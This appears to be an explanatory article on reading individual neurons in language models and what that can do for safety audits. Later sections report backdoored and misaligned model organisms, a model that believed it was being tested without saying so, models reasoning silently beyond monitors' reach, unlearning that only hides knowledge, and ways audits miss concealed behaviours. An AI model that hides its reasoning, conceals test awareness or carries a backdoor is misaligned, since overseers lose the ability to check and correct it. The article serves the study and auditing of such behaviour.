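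The model first had to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In practice, most of the passages it picks out may still be wrong, because strong activations are rare. Suppose the model makes both kinds of mistake 5% of the time, and the neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages. The model will pick out 95 of the 100, but also 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its selections will be right. If most of its mistakes are missed activations, that share will be much higher.

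Random text is also easy to tell apart from text that activates a neuron. The description "cities" is enough to distinguish a passage about Paris from a recipe, even if the neuron responds to place names of every kind. To test whether "cities" is the right label, a researcher would have to include passages about countries and rivers. Random directions are a useful comparison here too. If agents could describe them well enough to score nearly 95%, the score would reflect how easy the task is more than anything about neurons.

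In another test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these simulated values into the network. The score compares the damage that the simulation repairs with the most that could be repaired:

share recovered = (loss with the neuron ablated − loss with simulated activations) / (loss with the neuron ablated − loss at the ceiling)

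In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation achieved an average of 73% of the loss reduction from the best possible repair. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.0100 and the best possible repair lowered it by 0.0080, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation lowered it by 0.0058, or 58% of the increase. This test is harder than detection because the simulation has to get both the place and the strength of an activation roughly right. Unlike a correlation, it also gives more weight to mistakes that affect the network's predictions.

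Finally, the model wrote new text to activate each neuron. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the text was new, this is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations, but it is little evidence that they are complete. A neuron with two meanings could pass this test with a description of only one, since the model only has to find one way to activate it.

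These results look far better than those of the 2023 study in which only half of the passages that activated a neuron matched its GPT-4 description. Part of the improvement comes from better descriptions and newer models, and part from an easier test. The simulation test covered only strong activations, while the 2023 study counted every activation above zero.

### Reading neurons by what they add

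An automatic description can miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, point out that one neuron promotes "John", for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its description covers only when the neuron fires and doesn't mention John.

The neuron also shows why it is important to check the activation's sign. The neuron is gated, and when its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. Someone who looked up the tokens that the output vector promotes would misread the neuron, because "John" lies in the opposite direction.

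In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because context affects only when and how strongly the neuron adds its fixed output vector. On this view, a neuron can respond to many unrelated things and still have one clear meaning.

To read neurons far from the end of the network, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In outline, it replaces the direct effect described earlier with

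effect on a token's score ≈ activation × (u · J w_out)

where w_out is the neuron's output vector, u is the vector for the token, and J is an average Jacobian. J translates a small change in the middle of the network into its typical effect at the end.

Averaging also weakens the method, because if a vector makes "John" more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the two effects can cancel out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor results.

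Shone and Dunlap used output vectors and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with studies that found several meanings in the texts that activate a neuron. The "John" neuron has at least two meanings judged by its inputs, but only one judged by its output. A researcher needs to know about both the software and the Gospel to predict when it will fire, but knowing about "John" may be enough to predict what happens when someone switches it off.

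Even at this low rate, many neurons could still mix concepts. If 20,000 neurons contributed to a prediction and the rate held for all of them, up to 200 would each be adding two unrelated concepts.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a vector means the same thing in different layers. Earlier work had suggested that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, so each layer would need its own dictionary. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If a neuron in layer 15 and another in layer 22 have similar output vectors, they probably do similar things.

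Shone and Dunlap also find that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are both distributed and readable. For the capital of France, for example, the neurons might represent France, capitals, European cities and Paris.

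How much this explains depends on what counts as related. Many neurons that are active on a question about France will be related to France, whether or not they help produce the answer. The result would be stronger if the neurons that matter for the answer were more closely related to it than the other active neurons are. Even then, a list of related concepts would not show how the model combines them to reach "Paris" instead of "Lyon".

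### Small groups that explain part of a prediction

Shilov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. Instead of choosing neurons and asking what each one means, they took 10 million varied prompts and looked for small groups of neurons that explained the model's predictions. They estimated each neuron's influence on a prediction as

influence = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top choice for the next token. A neuron with an activation of 2 has an influence of 0.6 if log p changes by 0.3 for each unit of activation. One with an activation of 10 has an influence of only 0.1 if log p changes by 0.01 per unit.

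For every prompt, the researchers recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a standard algorithm to divide this network of links into groups. They tested groups of up to 128 neurons on new prompts with the three ablation tests described earlier, which check whether the group is needed, whether it is sufficient within its layers, and whether those layers matter.

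The group for "an" has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally continues with "essential". Without the group, its top choice is "crucial", which doesn't fit after "an". The researchers tested the group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" and measured how far the predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

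| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six "an" neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four that are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six "an" neurons | 0.053 |

The six layers have 86,016 neurons, and on most of these prompts the model can do without nearly all of them as long as it keeps these ten.

The six neurons are not equally important. Shilov and colleagues removed every neuron in these layers except the four and the six, then tried every combination of the six. With none of the six, the average divergence was 4.56. With only the neuron in layer 14, it was 0.68. Yet removing that neuron while keeping the other five left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. The researchers compare this to redundant voting. Judged by a single ablation, the most powerful neuron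 in the group would have seemed to do nothing. Other groups have much less redundancy. In the group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The method found thousands of groups of neurons, and on 10.3% of the new prompts at least one group explained the contribution of at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% for at least four of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and to 3.3% for at least twelve. With groups limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer was still 6.7%. These explanations are partial because the rest of the network, including all the attention blocks, keeps running.

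To see how much of the coverage could be due to chance, the researchers swapped neurons between groups in the same layer. The shuffled groups had the same sizes and the same influential neurons, but in the wrong combinations. This is a stricter baseline than groups of randomly chosen neurons, most of which would have little influence. In a smaller run with a million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. That is more than a quarter of the real groups' coverage, perhaps because some shuffled groups still contain one neuron that matters a great deal.

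In the same run, Shilov and colleagues compared ways of choosing neurons. Groups chosen by ranking neurons on activation alone explained only about 2.5–2.7% of prompts, no better than the shuffled groups. A neuron can therefore be strongly active without having much influence, which is a reason for caution about sparsity tests that keep the most active neurons.

The predictions that the groups explain are also mostly simple. A language model sorted the groups by function. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 31% of the explained prompts, holding back a particular word 20%, formatting 19% and grammar 15%. Retrieval and computation, such as recalling facts and doing arithmetic, made up only 3%.

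Neurons may explain more than the 10.3%. The method looked only at the last token of each prompt, so it would miss a mechanism in which some neurons read a number early in the text and others use it later. It also left out the last two layers and, at any one setting, allowed each neuron to belong to only one group, although a neuron may well take part in several mechanisms. Changing the prompts also changed which groups the method found.

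The study helps to explain why many neurons can be readable even though few seem to matter on their own. In the 2023 test of GPT-4's descriptions, changing a single neuron never changed the model's answer in the expected way. If several neurons promote the same word, each can be labeled correctly yet have a negligible effect on its own. Arora and colleagues likewise traced subject-verb agreement to a circuit of many neurons.

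### The texts that a neuron gets to see

A neuron may look selective because its inputs have already been sorted. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router does this by choosing which experts receive each token. If a neuron responds to both numbers and punctuation but its expert receives only numbers, all its recorded activations will be on numbers, and it will look like it detects only numbers.

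The clustering check by inneratom-ai suggests that such sorting explains much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two mixture-of-experts models. The group counted a neuron as selective if its strongest activations came from only a few distinct tokens.

The labels are still useful despite this objection. A neuron that never receives punctuation can't interfere with how the model processes punctuation, and "number detector" correctly describes what the neuron does in practice. But the objection weakens any generalization from a model with a router to neurons in general, since the same neuron would receive every token in an ordinary model. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

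People who collect the texts also sort a neuron's inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work by Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues but wants to know which prompts and documents their results come from. Researchers want explanations partly so that they can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Success on ordinary text doesn't show that the labels can do this, and the author proposes several harder kinds of text:

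- patterns invented for the test, which the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that had a special role in training
- attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules

The author also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This standard would be hard for many labels to meet. If a prompt is about football, knowing that the football neurons are active doesn't help much in predicting what the model will do.

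Two earlier findings give this objection some support. In the BERT results, the same unit seemed to represent different things in different collections of text, and Shilov and colleagues' groups changed with the prompts. On the other hand, a model used Tigges and colleagues' descriptions to help write new text, which activated the neurons as predicted. Repeating the detection and simulation tests with the existing descriptions on the five kinds of text above would be more informative. If the scores held up, the objection would be much weaker.

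### What critics mean by understanding

*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes mixed reactions to Cammarata's essay. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the 2023 test of GPT-4's descriptions, said that it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts was responding to the essay alone. Tigges and colleagues published their measurements about three weeks later, and these address his objection that the essay was a hunch better than his objection that the problems remained as hard as before.

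Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other, because they refer to different kinds of understanding. Someone could accurately label every neuron in a model without being able to explain how the neurons together produce a proof or a plan. Hilton's figure is better read as a judgement about how far the field has to go than as a measurement.

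Labels may not be enough, partly because some connections between neurons may be interference weights of the kind that Turner and colleagues study. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together. Someone reading only the weights would have thought these connections mattered. The same could happen with neurons, so researchers would also have to check which connections the model uses on real text.

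The 90% estimate needs a separate test, with raters who didn't develop the method and a threshold chosen in advance. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of this kind.

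## What can neuron reading do for checking a model's safety?

Neurons can help researchers detect harmful text, change how a model behaves and find out what finetuning did to it. They are much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a harmful behaviour may have no readable neuron of its own, and a search can miss one that exists.

Most of the evidence comes from the second post by Shone and Dunlap, who tested neurons in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Checking a model's safety doesn't require every neuron to be readable. For example, someone checking for deception needs only a few neurons that track it.

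Many safety checks rely on reading a model's output, including the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic worries that these checks will become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work something out silently, its activations may be the only record of how it did so.

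### No second model to train

Most tools for looking inside a model need training of their own. Probes and many steering vectors need labelled examples, SAEs need a large dictionary, and natural language autoencoders need two further language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The extra training can be worthwhile. When they used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

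Neurons need no such training, though they still have to be described. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 describing all the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but those descriptions can be reused in every later search, for any behaviour.

Reading neurons also helps when nobody has labelled examples. To train a probe for sabotage, researchers need examples of a model committing sabotage and examples of it not doing so. They may lack these if they don't yet know what the model does wrong.

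### Detecting harmful text

Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions, and the tokens that their output vectors promoted according to the J-lens. They then used these neurons as detectors, without any training on labelled text.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did. One likely reason is that neurons respond to words in context. "How do I kill a frozen program?" contains a violent word but is harmless, while a request for help hurting someone may contain none of the keywords. By the middle of the network, the residual stream holds information about the whole sentence, so a neuron there can respond differently to the two requests.

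Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. From the labels, a classifier can learn where a category ends and how to weigh many signals. For example, a neuron for weapons might fire on a history of the First World War as well as on a request for weapon-making instructions. A classifier could learn to discount the history by also using a neuron for historical writing. Neurons are therefore most useful for new kinds of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet.

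A detector of harmful text does not necessarily detect harmful behaviour, since a model can read about fraud without committing it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for the neurons behind refusals in models that process both images and text, and tries to avoid confusing the two. The researchers label each request by whether the model refused it, then keep only the harmful requests that it refused and the harmless ones that it answered.

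This doesn't fully solve the problem. In the remaining data, every refused request is harmful and every answered one is harmless, so a neuron that only recognises harmful content would still look like a refusal neuron. The discarded requests, especially harmful ones that the model answered, could distinguish the two kinds of neuron. The researchers' next step, changing the candidates' activations and checking whether the model still refuses, is therefore much more important than the initial selection.

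### Steering with a single neuron

To steer a model with a neuron, researchers add its output vector to the residual stream at a strength c that they choose themselves, whatever the context:

new stream = old stream + c × w_out

Shone and Dunlap found that steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. If this holds widely, researchers can often find a suitable steering vector among the neurons instead of training one. But even if a neuron's vector can produce a behaviour, that neuron may not be what causes the behaviour in normal use.

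*Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, shows how much changing one neuron can alter a model's answer about its identity. It records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when researchers raised and then lowered the activation of each of its 442,368 MLP neurons, one at a time. About 3.9% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. Raising one neuron in layer 7 produced a reply that identified it as a smallpox virus.

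The pushes were very strong. The researchers set

c = ± α × r / |w_out|

where r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. They started with α = 1.25 and reduced it in steps to 0.5 if the reply was incoherent. If the stream had a length of 100, the first push would add a vector of length 125. In normal use, one neuron out of 12,288 in a layer probably contributes far less. The smallpox reply shows what a large push in that direction can do, and is no evidence that Qwen3-8B has a hidden identity.

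Strong pushes also made the replies unstable. About a third changed when the researchers altered only the batch, meaning the set of prompts processed together. Pushing the model equally hard in random directions would show whether neurons produce strange identities more often than random directions do.

Ablation is a better test of what a neuron does in normal use, because it removes only what the neuron contributes at its usual activation.

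### The same neuron before and after finetuning

Finetuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. It usually changes the weights and leaves the layout alone, so neuron 500 in layer 12 of the finetuned model is a changed version of neuron 500 in layer 12 of the original. Researchers can compare the two directly. If the neuron's activation on some token goes from a to a′ and its output vector goes from w to w′, its contribution to the stream changes by

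a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first term comes from the change in how strongly the neuron fires, and the second from the change in its output vector. Suppose a neuron promotes insults, and finetuning raises its activation on polite questions from 0.1 to 3 but barely changes its output vector. Nearly all of the change is then in the first term. The neuron still promotes insults, but now does so on polite questions. If the output vector had changed direction instead, the old label would no longer describe what the neuron does.

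In a case study, Shone and Dunlap concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Researchers doing safety checks could therefore describe the original model's neurons once and reuse the descriptions for its finetuned versions. Learned dictionaries are harder to compare across versions because many of their features depend on the random weights they started from.

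Shone and Dunlap worked with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known problem. They used three kinds:

- Models with a backdoor behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase.
- Models with emergent misalignment learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour in finetuning and then began to behave badly in unrelated situations.
- Models that underwent subliminal learning picked up a trait from another model's outputs, although those outputs seemed to have nothing to do with it.

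Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its earlier version to look for the neurons behind the trained behaviour. They also built methods that use the weights to look for the behaviour, and report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Weights are especially useful for finding backdoors. Someone who doesn't know the trigger could try thousands of prompts without activating the relevant neurons, but the changes finetuning made to the weights are present whether or not the trigger appears.

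A neuron's activation can change after finetuning even if its own weights didn't. For example, a neuron in layer 20 may fire more because of changes in layer 5. To find the source, researchers can copy a neuron's original weights back into the finetuned model and check whether the behaviour under study weakens.

Model organisms may also be easier to investigate than models with unplanned problems. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations. They compared the model's activations on random, unrelated text before and after finetuning, and the difference on the first few tokens revealed that subject. Since such a simple method works, finding a narrowly finetuned model's problem by reading neurons is only weak evidence that the same approach would find one that arose during long and varied training.

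A fairer test would apply several methods to the same models without telling the auditors what is wrong with each model. AuditBench, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is a suitable collection of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders did better than other agents on an auditing benchmark. Comparing neuron reading with both these autoencoders and simple activation differences would show how much it adds.

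The comparison also needs an earlier version that lacks the problem. If a model learned to deceive in pretraining, comparing it with its finetuned version may reveal nothing about the deception, because both versions have it.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine unlearning, a kind of finetuning meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. They studied publicly available models trained to forget cybersecurity material, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that answers hazardous questions poorly may therefore still have the knowledge.

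### What finding a neuron does and doesn't prove

A readable neuron for a bad behaviour is evidence that the model represents the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the model engages in it. A model trained on novels, news and court reports will almost certainly represent lying, even if its own answers are honest.

Suppose one model in ten lies about its work, and an auditor can look for different kinds of evidence. The first two columns of numbers are invented, and the last two follow from them:

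| Evidence | Found in models that lie | Found in honest models | Chance that the model lies, if found | Chance that it lies, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron that responds to text about lying | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| A neuron whose removal stops the model from lying | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| The same, with a more thorough search | 90% | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |

The neuron that responds to text about lying doesn't help show whether a model lies, because honest models have it too. Causal evidence is strong when the auditor finds it. When the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the model lies only falls from 10% to 5.3%, because the search misses half of the models that lie. Finding nothing would be much more informative after a more thorough search, but there are several reasons to expect misses.

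The behaviour may be spread over many neurons. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives an example of a trained trait that lies along a direction in the residual stream. The researchers gave a "teacher" model some trait through a prompt, had it generate sequences of numbers, and finetuned a "student" model on them. Over the first 1,000 steps of training, the change in the student's activations became steadily more similar to the vector associated with the teacher's trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt instead, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

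Many neurons could each contribute a little to a trait's direction in the residual stream, and each might have an accurate label that doesn't mention the trait. Comparing the whole stream before and after finetuning would reveal a shift along that direction much more easily than reading the neurons one by one.

Backup neurons can also hide each other, so *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* repeats its search. It finds neurons that contribute to refusals, ablates them, and searches again for others that have taken over their role.

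A backdoor could also go unnoticed in weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues could describe less precisely than strong ones. Removing most of the weak activations raised the average loss only slightly, but the average would barely change even if the removal destroyed a backdoor that affected one prompt in a million.

A search of neurons also misses any changes that finetuning makes to attention. Even the MLPs may have too many neurons for a person to read about. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs so many neurons for a single token that reading their labels, at ten seconds each, would take almost 800 hours. Auditors therefore have to rely on automatic searches and on their choice of what to search for.

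Barez and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough for the most serious failures, and warn that safety guarantees based on partial understanding may fail unexpectedly. Auditors can at least estimate how often a search misses by testing it on models with implanted behaviours. If it finds the behaviour in 40 of 50 such models, its estimated miss rate is 20% for behaviours of that kind. The rate could be much higher for a behaviour that nobody implanted, particularly one that a model learned during training to conceal.
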